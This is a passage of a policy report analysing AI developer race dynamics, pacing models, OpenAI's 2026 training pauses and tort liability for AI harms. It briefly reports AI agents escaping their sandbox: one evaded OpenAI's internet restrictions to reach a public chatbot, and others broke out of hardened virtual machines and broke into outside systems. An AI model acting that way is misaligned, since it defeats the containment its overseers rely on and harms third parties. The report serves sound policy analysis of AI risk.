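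No one measured k either. Gan chose the value at which three racing developers would spend half of their computing power on research, because the scenario assumes that speed. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75% of the 8.3%, so the contest effect must account for the rest. The calculation shows how strong the contest would need to be if developers knowingly raced that fast into that much danger, but it is weak evidence that the contest is that strong.

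A simpler explanation for the haste is that developers think the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the model can explain the assumed speed without a contest for first place, because discounting and the hazard externality are enough to produce it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those answers do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the figure for full speed is presumably higher. But developers whose own estimates are that low could be racing mainly because they see little danger, in which case they would need better information as much as better incentives.

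The length of the takeoff matters less, unless it is short. If it takes 36 months at full speed, the contest accounts for about the same share of the gap as before. If it takes less than about 13 months, no value of k makes developers choose to spend half of their computing power on research, and at the original value of k they race as fast as the model permits.

Safety effort stays at 5% in this model, so developers can become safer only by going slower. Real developers can also hire testers or move computing power into safety research, as they do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, so the common rule probably looks more drastic here than it would need to be. It leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is effectively a pause. When Gan limits the rule to a delay of 12 months, developers use 7.7% of their computing power for capability research, the takeoff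 lasts 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 47%. A modest speed limit would therefore bring some of the benefit but nowhere near most of it, if nothing else about safety changes. Requiring more safety effort would also help, although racing developers would use part of the added safety to go faster.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, reasoning that an AI still under control by then could help control its successors. Each month of delay then adds a month of risk, which gives developers a reason to hurry that they may not have in reality. If the most capable models remained dangerous after the takeoff, a month of delay would mean one more month with a less dangerous model and one fewer with a very dangerous one, so going slower would look better than it does in the table.

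The model leaves out the public, which is its largest omission for a study of external costs. A catastrophe in the model destroys only what the developers own, and the common rule maximises their joint profit. Suppose that outsiders would lose nine times as much as the developers in a catastrophe and nothing by waiting. A rule that counted everyone's losses would then justify a month of delay for a hazard reduction of 0.025%, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. But outsiders may also lose by waiting, as patients do when a new drug comes late. If they lost nine times as much as the developers by waiting, the figure would return to 0.25%. The common rule may therefore not set the best speed for society, and whether it is too fast depends on how much the public gains from having advanced AI sooner.

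The models also leave out most of the ways rivals respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that developers in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues decide once and never revise their decision. Developers in Gan's model likewise choose one research share for the whole takeoff. Developers that can observe and respond to each other may hold back where these models predict a race.

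### Why paying for the harm is not enough

A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused could still move too fast. Take again the developer that would earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model in March instead of April. Suppose $150 million of this is business taken from a rival, so the early release creates only $50 million of new value. Suppose also that it adds $150 million to the expected harm, rather than the earlier $500 million. The added harm then exceeds the new value by $100 million, so the developer should wait. But even if it has to pay the full $150 million, it still comes out $50 million ahead by releasing in March. To remove that incentive, the state would have to charge at least $50 million more than the harm, or the business the developer could take by releasing early would have to fall by at least a third.

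The same problem appears on a larger scale in the second row of Gan's table, where developers count all the harm their speed does to the industry but still compete for the prize. Their chance of catastrophe is 33%, well below 75% but well above the 6% under a common rule. If they also counted the public's losses, they would slow further, but the speed that is best for society would fall too. A month of haste would still be worth 2.75% of its payoff to a developer and 0.25% to the industry, so unless the public also gained from the haste, developers that counted all the harm would still go too fast.

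A large enough charge could outweigh the contest effect. In Gan's example, a developer would accept as much delay as the common rule requires if it stood to lose 33 times its own stake in a catastrophe. The harm from a global catastrophe could easily be that large. Tan finds that liability for both players' full losses would eliminate the suicide region, but this only stops developers from deploying at a loss, which is a weaker standard than deploying at the best time. Both results depend on the developer expecting to pay. In Gan's model, the catastrophe takes everything the developer owns, so a court could not add to its losses. Tan accepts that nobody could enforce such a judgment after the worst outcomes, but argues that the threat would still deter developers because they cannot know in advance whether a failure will be survivable.

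*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reaches a similar division of labour from a different economic model. Two developers each decide whether to release now or test first, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market. The paper begins with a monopolist, which bears only part of the harm it causes and collects only part of the benefit. It releases at the right time if the two proportions are equal. If customers gain twice as much from the AI model as the developer earns, the developer collects one third of the total benefit, so it should bear one third of the harm. This is one answer to the worry that full liability would make developers too slow.

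When two developers compete, either may release too early to secure the larger market share, even if liability is set correctly. In some cases, each does so only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend a second step: reducing the advantage of being first and the similarity between rival models. They doubt that governments have good tools for this. The advantage exists partly because early users supply data, a developer's best model helps build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch. If the second step fails, they see a case for regulating releases directly.

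By Gan's figures, if the second step made a head start count for half as much, with k at 0.0375, racing developers would spend 8% of their computing power on research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%, without anyone paying for harm. Rules that let customers move their data and settings to a rival would lower k, but nobody knows by how much.

Competition can also make developers too slow. In Choi and colleagues' model, each developer may wait for the other to take the risk of releasing first when their AI systems are so alike that one release shows whether both are safe, and private testing shows little. This result assumes that a developer can withdraw a release that goes wrong, which is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad advice but much less so for a system that has escaped control. Some reward for going first is probably useful when withdrawing the release would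 stop the harm.

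## What restrains rivals when no rule does

Developers have their own reasons to be careful. A catastrophe would end their profits, customers avoid models that get them into trouble, and a reputation for recklessness drives away staff. These pressures would make new rules unnecessary if they were strong enough, but they work only through the developer's own losses, so their strength depends on how closely those losses match the harm to everyone else.

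### Fear of a disaster that ends the race

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether fear of disaster alone would stop two developers that can watch and respond to each other. Each developer advances at a fixed speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. Progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. It also brings a growing hazard of a disaster that would permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard comes only from advancing the technology, so once both have stopped they are safe and keep earning from what they have built.

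While the two developers are level, each compares the hazard with the rate at which further progress would raise its profit if its rival stood still. At first the gain is larger. Once the hazard is larger, neither developer wants to continue alone. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, so they need no promise or contract. In this model, rivalry therefore does not lead to an endless race, provided that each developer notices at once when the other stops.

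The developers may still stop very late. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with time counted in years, progress raises the value of a developer's products at a rate of 30% a year, and customers won from a rival that stands still add another 50%. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40%. Both developers continue until the hazard reaches 80%, after about three and a half years. These figures imply a 78% chance that the disaster strikes before they stop.

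If the two developers could agree on a common stopping date, they would do best to stop after one year, when the chance of disaster is 22%. The rest of the danger comes from the contest effect. An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither developer gains by changing only its own. The example may also have equilibria in which one developer stops earlier, but the chance of disaster is at least 44% in all of them.

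The restraint is weaker still if an AI model remains dangerous after its developer stops improving it. Stopping then keeps the danger to the developer from growing but doesn't remove it. With the same figures, two evenly matched rivals would never both want to stop. Fudenberg and Koh add that a uniformly higher hazard would prolong such a race, because developers that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect.

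### A rival that may never stop

A developer may also suspect that its rival will keep racing whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival irrational, but a rational rival that thinks the danger is small would behave the same way.

A second example in the paper shows how much trust a developer needs before it will stop first. The hazard is now constant and so high that a race lasts only about a year on average before disaster strikes. If both developers stop, each can expect future profits worth 10 years of its current profit. If both race forever, the figure is 1.18 years. A developer that stops while its rival races on gets 0.74 years, because it loses customers and the disaster still comes. If p is the chance that the rival is rational and will stop in response, stopping first pays when

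10p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 1.18

which means that p must be at least 4.7%. Below that level of trust, even two rational developers race until disaster strikes. Above it, they become much less likely to do so. If each gives the other a 20% chance of being rational, the chance that two rational developers race forever is at most 4%. When developers notice each other's decisions only after a delay, there can also be a middle range of trust in which stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria.

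So a developer will stop even if it trusts its rival only a little, because continuing to race is worth almost nothing to it. Outsiders need much stronger assurance that both developers are rational. If each independently has a 90% chance of being rational, there is a 19% chance that at least one is not, and that one will bring about the disaster even if the other stops.

### Slowing down and speeding up again

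Real developers can slow down without giving up for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each developer choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. The hazard, which again threatens both developers' profits, arises only when the most advanced model exceeds what safety research can handle. Under pacing, a developer that is ahead may wait for its rival to catch up, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety research.

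Three numbers determine what happens if the hazard is the same however far AI outruns safety research:

- α is the rate at which a developer's profit grows from its own progress at full speed.
- β is the rate at which its rival's progress at full speed reduces that profit.
- g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed.

When both developers race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this difference, both prefer to race. A developer that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If the hazard is higher than this lost growth, a developer in the lead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

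Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.6, β is 0.4 and g is one half. A year of progress at full speed then raises a developer's own profit by 82% and cuts its rival's by a third. The model gives three regions:

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in a year | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Below 9.5% | Racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 9.5% to 26% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.3 | Above 26% | Pacing only |

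The middle region offers the most hope for restraint without rules. At a hazard of 0.2 and a discount rate of 30% a year, pacing is worth 5 years of current profit to each developer and racing only 3.3. Developers may still race, because one that slows down alone gives up its lead for a brief period of safety. But they can also keep pacing if each expects the other to race forever once either starts racing. Public statements such as those at Davos could matter here, even though making them requires no sacrifice, because they change what each developer expects of its rivals.

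The low end of the hazard scale is the worrying part for outsiders. At a hazard of 0.09 a year, a disaster is more likely than not within eight years, yet the developers race because the extra profit is worth the risk to them. Fudenberg and Koh count only the developers' lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also took some of society's losses into account.

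Pacing also has to start early. In the middle-region example, level developers will wait for safety research only if it can catch up within about 19 months. If it is further behind, they would lose too much growth by waiting while the existing models remained dangerous, so they keep racing. Faster safety research shortens the wait and lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes attractive. If it moved at three quarters of full speed instead of half, racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.2.

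Nobody knows which region the real developers are in. Anthropic's rapid growth suggests that the return on progress may be far higher than in the example, in which case developers would tolerate far more danger before slowing down. Real developers also disagree about the hazard, whereas both developers in the model know it exactly. Many people closest to the work do not seem to rely on self-interest. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement on pacing, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as urging the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

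### What customers will pay for

Most harm from AI is far smaller than a catastrophe, and some of it falls on the businesses that use the models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot on its model. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose customers or be fined. The agency will therefore pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, so the developer has a reason to improve the model even though it bears none of these costs itself.

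Competition strengthens the agencies' own interest in safety, because an agency with fewer costly accidents can offer a better price and win customers from the others. With five agencies selling moderately similar trips, Tsoy's formulas imply that each values a saving in its costs 2.3 times as highly as the whole industry does. This contest effect generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety training than would maximise the industry's profit. But more competitors also leave each agency with less business to protect, which lowers its spending.

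The developer, by contrast, may spend too little. Suppose ten agencies would each save $500,000 if the developer spent $4 million on safety training. The training is worth $5 million to them in total, but if bargaining gives the developer half of that gain, it can raise its fees by only $2.5 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be willing to cover the cost together, but each negotiates its own fee and has no reason to pay for the others.

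Suppose the same training would also make the model less useful to hackers, saving hospitals $20 million. This would not lower the agencies' bills, so they would not pay extra for it, and the developer would still not do the training. In Tsoy's main model, even a traveller's losses count only so far as they cost the agency business or lead to a penalty. Strangers' losses affect the price of an AI model only when someone makes the agencies or the developer pay for them. Tsoy finds that higher fines for accidents would increase safety investment, but fines are a kind of rule.

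The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and, in its main version, has only one developer, so it cannot show whether customers' demand for safety would outweigh the rewards of releasing first. Customers who could switch developers might insist on more reliable AI systems, but they might also leave for a developer with a more capable system.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Concern for its reputation could lead a company to protect strangers even when pressure from customers does not, because employees, investors and the public also judge it by the harm it does to others. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best recent test of this. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its voluntary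 safety rules, the Preparedness Framework.

For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs and tests continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

Slowing down was a real sacrifice for OpenAI. The company estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, as 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. It was also behind Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and some shareholders were disappointed. OpenAI's decision to slow down while trailing a rival is evidence against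 the view that competition makes all restraint impossible.

But the restraint was short and partial. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had resumed some of the work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September. Demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The pause therefore probably lost OpenAI few customers that it had the capacity to serve.

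OpenAI's slowdown also doesn't show what developers do when they expect no rules. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action in the Senate. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) noted the day after OpenAI's announcement that the White House was planning to vet the most capable models before release. OpenAI may have slowed down partly to avoid stricter rules. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a developer paused for safety or because a training run went badly, a doubt that 刘 found among people commenting on the news.

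At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rivals, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Later that month, an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI responded by halting training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI later stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the pause in training and testing lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

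This second pause is better evidence of concern about safety, because OpenAI followed it with costly changes. It moved training and testing offline and had its strongest models attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists what the attacking agents found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. But the incident came only weeks after OpenAI tightened its research environments, so the safety effort it chose in August was not enough.

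Both pauses followed incidents. Reputation gives developers less reason to prevent harm that nobody would notice, such as the break-ins by Anthropic's models that two of the victims had missed.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers can also set rules for themselves in advance, but they can rewrite them just when the rules begin to matter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the critical level. Such revisions do not necessarily weaken the rules. By November, OpenAI had begun to require a written, evidence-based safety argument and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

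Other changes did loosen commitments or testing, and competition seems to have played a part:

- **OpenAI's 2025 framework.** In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to the Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.
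- **Shorter tests at OpenAI.** The same month, Criddle (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for some earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.
- **Anthropic's 2026 policy.** In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a more capable model unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

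Anthropic's decision is the clearest evidence that competition weakens commitments, because a senior executive cited competition as a reason. But a company that no longer wants to keep a promise has an interest in blaming its rivals. The report that tests became shorter relies on anonymous sources, and automation could explain part of the change. OpenAI's clause shows that the company prepared for pressure from rivals, but doesn't show that it gave in. Nobody can observe how the same developers would have behaved without competitors. The experiment in which players who fell behind took more risks also suggests that competition weakens commitments, but it cannot show how large the effect is in real companies.

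A clause like OpenAI's could even support restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that two developers can keep each other pacing by threatening to race if the other breaks away. The threat works only if the rival prefers pacing to racing. A rival that sees little danger will release its model anyway, and if OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards, outsiders face two risky models instead of one.

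## Liability for harm already done

A court can make a developer compensate strangers it harms. This matters because customers seldom pay for the safety of strangers, and a developer can rewrite its own promises. Tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them, works mainly through damages, payments meant to cover the victim's loss. Developers pay damages after the harm, but the prospect of paying influences their earlier decisions. A developer that sees a 10% chance of having to pay $100 million for a release faces an expected cost of $10 million, as if the state had taxed the release by that amount.

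Liability requires the state to know less than a tax does. Suppose a release has somewhere between a 0.1% and a 5% chance of doing $1 billion of harm. Officials taxing it in advance would have to choose a figure between $1 million and $50 million. Under liability, the developer, which usually has the best evidence, estimates the odds, and a court measures the harm only if it happens. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, counts this as an advantage over taxes wherever actual harm is easier to measure than expected harm. But liability depends on the developer's estimate being accurate, and a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will behave as if damages were zero.

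This advantage belongs to strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Most accidents fall under negligence instead, where a party pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The court must then determine how much care was reasonable and how much the developer took, as well as the size of the harm.

### What negligence leaves out

If courts set the standard of care correctly, strict liability and negligence lead people to take the same precautions. But the two rules lead people to do different amounts of the dangerous activity, a distinction Shavell introduced in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). An example from his *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) applies well to an AI developer.

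Suppose each new model that a developer releases has a 15% chance of doing $100 million of harm to outsiders. Spending $3 million on testing lowers the chance to 10%, and a further $3 million lowers it to 8%. The first $3 million saves $5 million of expected harm, but the second saves only $2 million. Reasonable care therefore means spending $3 million, which leaves $10 million of expected harm per release. Before testing costs, the developer earns $40 million from its first release in a year, $20 million from the second, $9 million from the third and $2 million from the fourth. If those earnings are also the full value of the releases to society, the rules give these results, in millions of dollars:

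| Rule | Testing per release | Releases | Expected harm | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 4 | 60 | 11 |
| Negligence | 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Strict liability | 3 | 2 | 20 | 34 |

Under negligence, the developer spends $3 million on testing the third release and earns $9 million from it, so it goes ahead with the release. Outsiders bear the remaining $10 million of expected harm, because a developer that took reasonable care owes them nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for that harm, which would raise its expected cost to $13 million, so it would skip the release.

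In a race, releasing a model a month earlier is also a way of doing more of the activity, so under a negligence rule developers are not liable for much of the harm that speed causes. A court could in principle find the release itself negligent, however carefully it was done. American legal doctrine allows this for a driver who takes an icy mountain road for no good reason, even if they drive carefully. But the court would have to weigh the benefits of the activity, and Shavell doubts that courts can usually do so. This would be especially hard for a frontier model, whose benefits may be very large.

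Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A developer's equivalent might be how carefully its staff read the records of test runs. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing for careless reading if a court never learns of it.

Neither rule removes the contest effect. Even a strictly liable developer may release a model too early if part of its gain comes from taking a rival's customers.

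### Is frontier AI like dynamite?

American courts reserve strict liability mostly for a short list of activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting and keeping wild animals. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that they should add frontier AI development to the list. He reasons that developers create large risks even when they are careful, that few others do anything similar, and that developers know better than any regulator how to reduce the danger. The argument also depends on courts being able to trace harm to a developer.

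Weil supports the claim about danger by pointing out that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem. A developer could follow every best practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) makes the same comparison with explosives and toxic chemicals.

The break-ins of 2026 give only limited support to the premise that care cannot remove the danger. Anthropic could have prevented its incidents by checking the test machines' internet access, which suggests that it took too little care. OpenAI's September incident is better evidence, because an agent got around restrictions that the company had tightened only weeks before. Even so, the case for calling AI abnormally dangerous depends heavily on forecasts, whereas blasting has a long record of injuries. Courts also usually look for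 a serious risk of physical harm, so a model that could only leak data might not qualify.

Strict liability would be a fairly inexpensive mistake if careful work left little danger, because careful developers would then pay little beyond the expense of defending lawsuits. If the remaining danger is large, a negligence rule leaves outsiders to bear most of the harm.

Whether the activity is uncommon depends on whether a court defines it as training frontier models, which only a few companies do, or using them, which millions of people do every day. The reason for requiring that an activity be uncommon favours Weil. Drivers endanger one another and all benefit from the roads, whereas people who live near a blasting site bear a risk that they do not impose on anyone else. Frontier development resembles blasting in this respect, but running a travel company's chatbot does not. A sensible version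 of the rule would therefore apply to training and releasing highly capable models and leave ordinary uses under negligence.

The weakest part of the case for liability is tracing the harm. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, which the Future of Life Institute calls an impossible burden when a few companies hold the evidence. But they still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Computer records made this possible for the break-ins, once someone checked them. Weil accepts that no one could bring a tort suit over election interference or misinformation, and that courts could not hold a developer liable for publishing methods that help others catch up and so cause the leaders to rush. Some of the damage done by the race itself would therefore escape liability.

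The developer is often the party best able to prevent harm, since only it can retrain a model or delay its release. But victims can take precautions too, and full compensation would weaken a hospital's reason to keep backups. Courts can respond with the defence of contributory negligence, which denies damages to a victim who failed to take reasonable care. They would then need to know what care to expect of hospitals, so strict liability would lose part of its advantage of requiring less information. Shavell's test for choosing between strict liability and negligence is whether society has more need to limit the injurer's activity or the victim's. Asking hospitals to use fewer computers makes little sense, so the test favours strict liability for the most dangerous models.

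Weil's argument is therefore strong for harm that a developer's own agents cause outside its systems, if the danger remains serious even when the developer takes reasonable care. It is weaker when the harm is diffuse or when someone else chose to cause it.

### When a criminal uses the model

Suppose a criminal pays a software company for a coding assistant built on a developer's model, bypasses the model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital. The criminal is the most to blame, but the hospital may never find him, and he may have no money. The hospital will therefore seek compensation from the developer that trained the model and the software company that deployed it. Weil expects the hospital to recover little under negligence law from a developer that ran the standard tests, even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

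The law already makes some people pay for harm done by others, despite the common objection that nobody should pay for another person's crime. An employer, for example, pays for an accident that an employee causes. Shavell gives two reasons for this practice: the party that pays can influence the one that causes the harm, and it can afford the damages. Both reasons apply to a developer that can monitor accounts and cut off suspicious customers. They apply less to a developer that has released a model for download, because it could decide whether to release the model but can no longer control how people use it.

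The comparison with gun manufacturers is less favourable to victims, because in 2005 Congress shielded those companies from most suits over crimes committed with their products. Weil replies that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, while AI developers can build safeguards that separate good uses from bad. This distinction is only partly right, because people keep finding ways round those safeguards.

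The court must next decide how much of the loss the model caused. In the earlier example of a $10 million attack, the model raised the chance of success from 40% to 60%, so there is a one-in-three chance that a successful attack would have failed without it. American civil courts normally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so the developer would pay nothing. If the court charged it for the whole loss, its expected bill would be $6 million, three times the $2 million of expected harm that the model added. Charging a third of the loss after each successful attack would bring the expected bill to $2 million. Courts rarely have such precise percentages, but charging a rough share would often come closer to the added harm than charging nothing or the whole loss.

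Splitting damages between the developer and the deployer creates a different problem, because it can leave each with too little incentive to prevent harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a $100 million attack. The developer could lower that chance by five percentage points with better safeguards, and the deployer could lower it by another five by checking its customers. Each measure costs $3 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm. If strict liability splits the damages equally, each party saves only $2.5 million by spending $3 million on its own measure, so neither acts.

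A negligence rule works better here. If the software company checks its customers and the developer skips its safeguards, the developer is the only careless party and faces a 15% chance of paying the full $100 million, so it would rather spend the $3 million. Shavell reaches the same conclusion for any group of injurers who act independently and face correct standards of care. A hybrid rule could charge both parties the full loss, but the hospital would then collect twice unless the state kept one of the payments.

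The developer and the software company also have a contract, so they could agree to adopt both measures and split the $4 million gain. The Future of Life Institute warns that in practice, developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the model. An informed company would demand a lower price or a safer model in return. But if the company would go bankrupt before paying, both sides can ignore part of the harm.

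The AI LEAD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would shift more liability to developers. Deployers would be liable for misuse and unauthorised changes but could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This suits flaws that only the developer can repair, but if applied too broadly, it would leave deployers with little reason to check their customers.

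### Lawsuits or rules in advance

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) sets out four tests for choosing between liability and rules that apply before any harm occurs: who knows more about the danger, whether those responsible can pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers know more than officials about their own models, which favours liability. But no developer sees everything that goes wrong at other companies. Anthropic looked for break-ins only after reading about OpenAI's, and a regulator that received reports from every developer might have warned it sooner. For dangers that no one understands yet, neither developers nor officials have much of an advantage.

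A company with Anthropic's revenue could pay damages for a hacked database or a disrupted hospital, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. For harm on that scale, the threat of ordinary damages adds little to a developer's existing fear of ruin.

Developers also have a fair chance of escaping suit, because victims may not notice a break-in, may live abroad, or may each lose too little to hire a lawyer. If courts hold a developer liable for only one in four of the harms it causes, Shavell would multiply the damages by four so that, on average, the developer pays for the full harm. But a developer that expected to pay four times the harm might choose not to search its own records, which is how Anthropic found its three incidents. Charging only ordinary damages to developers that report themselves would help, but they would still have a reason to stay silent, so liability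 works better alongside a duty to report incidents.

Lawsuits cost less to run than inspections when harm is rare, because nobody pays for a trial until something goes wrong, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. This advantage disappears when a harm affects many people. A million separate trials over fake images would cost far more than one rule about image generators. Even a single trial can be wasteful, because a victim will spend up to a dollar to prove one more dollar of loss, and the defendant will spend as much to disprove it. Shavell suggests that courts could often use rough averages for damages without weakening the incentive to take care.

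The four tests favour liability for moderate, traceable harms such as break-ins, and rules set in advance for catastrophes and for widespread harms that are hard to trace. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) found that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and some injurers escape paying. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung likewise see tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability should have the main role because it deals directly with the risks developers impose on others. But ordinary damages are least effective for the catastrophes that most worry him, and he proposes to cover those through punitive damages for smaller accidents.

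David Sacks, the White House adviser, goes further than Weil in relying on the courts. In September 2026 he told developers to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Product liability makes sellers pay for harm from defective products. In many American states, a victim who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a safer design was feasible. In those states, Sacks's position would leave victims uncompensated for harm that no feasible design would have prevented, much as negligence does, and this is the part of the danger that concerns Weil most.

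### American law in late 2026

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents that act on their own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). For example, the main federal hacking statute deals with intentional access, and OpenAI does not appear to have intended its models to enter Hugging Face's systems. Product liability normally concerns goods that a seller has put on the market, not models still in testing. In negligence cases, courts often refuse to award damages to strangers for purely financial losses, the usual result of a cyberattack.

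The best-known injury suits concern chatbots and their users. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go forward, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* counts the ruling among the first signs that courts will treat AI systems as products. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court will not decide whether the design was defective or caused the death.

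In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT sued for negligence and strict product liability. They alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to release its GPT-4o model ahead of Google. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and blamed misuse of the product. If a jury accepted the parents' account of the testing, haste would count as evidence of negligence, and developers would have a reason not to cut tests short to meet a release date. But both suits concern people who used the product, so they do little to settle what a developer owes to a third party such as Hugging Face.

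Congress has several proposals that would help strangers more directly:

- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House.
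- On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products, and a March 2026 draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would allow claims against developers in negligence, strict liability and warranty. Blackburn's draft would also override state rules on AI, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* noted.

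On the same day as Trahan's draft, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a broader framework for what Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described as "catastrophic" risks. The two proposals roughly match Shavell's division of labour, with lawsuits for identifiable victims and a wider set of measures for the largest dangers. Their prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The party is preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

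### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, even without proof of carelessness. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove a defect or its link to the harm, the court can presume either one, provided the victim shows that it is likely. These rules partly address the tracing problem.

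The directive covers fewer harms than its strict wording suggests. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work. Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the break-in it suffered. A developer can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. For a frontier model, this defence could exclude liability for harm that results from building something nobody yet understands, although member states may remove the defence in some cases.

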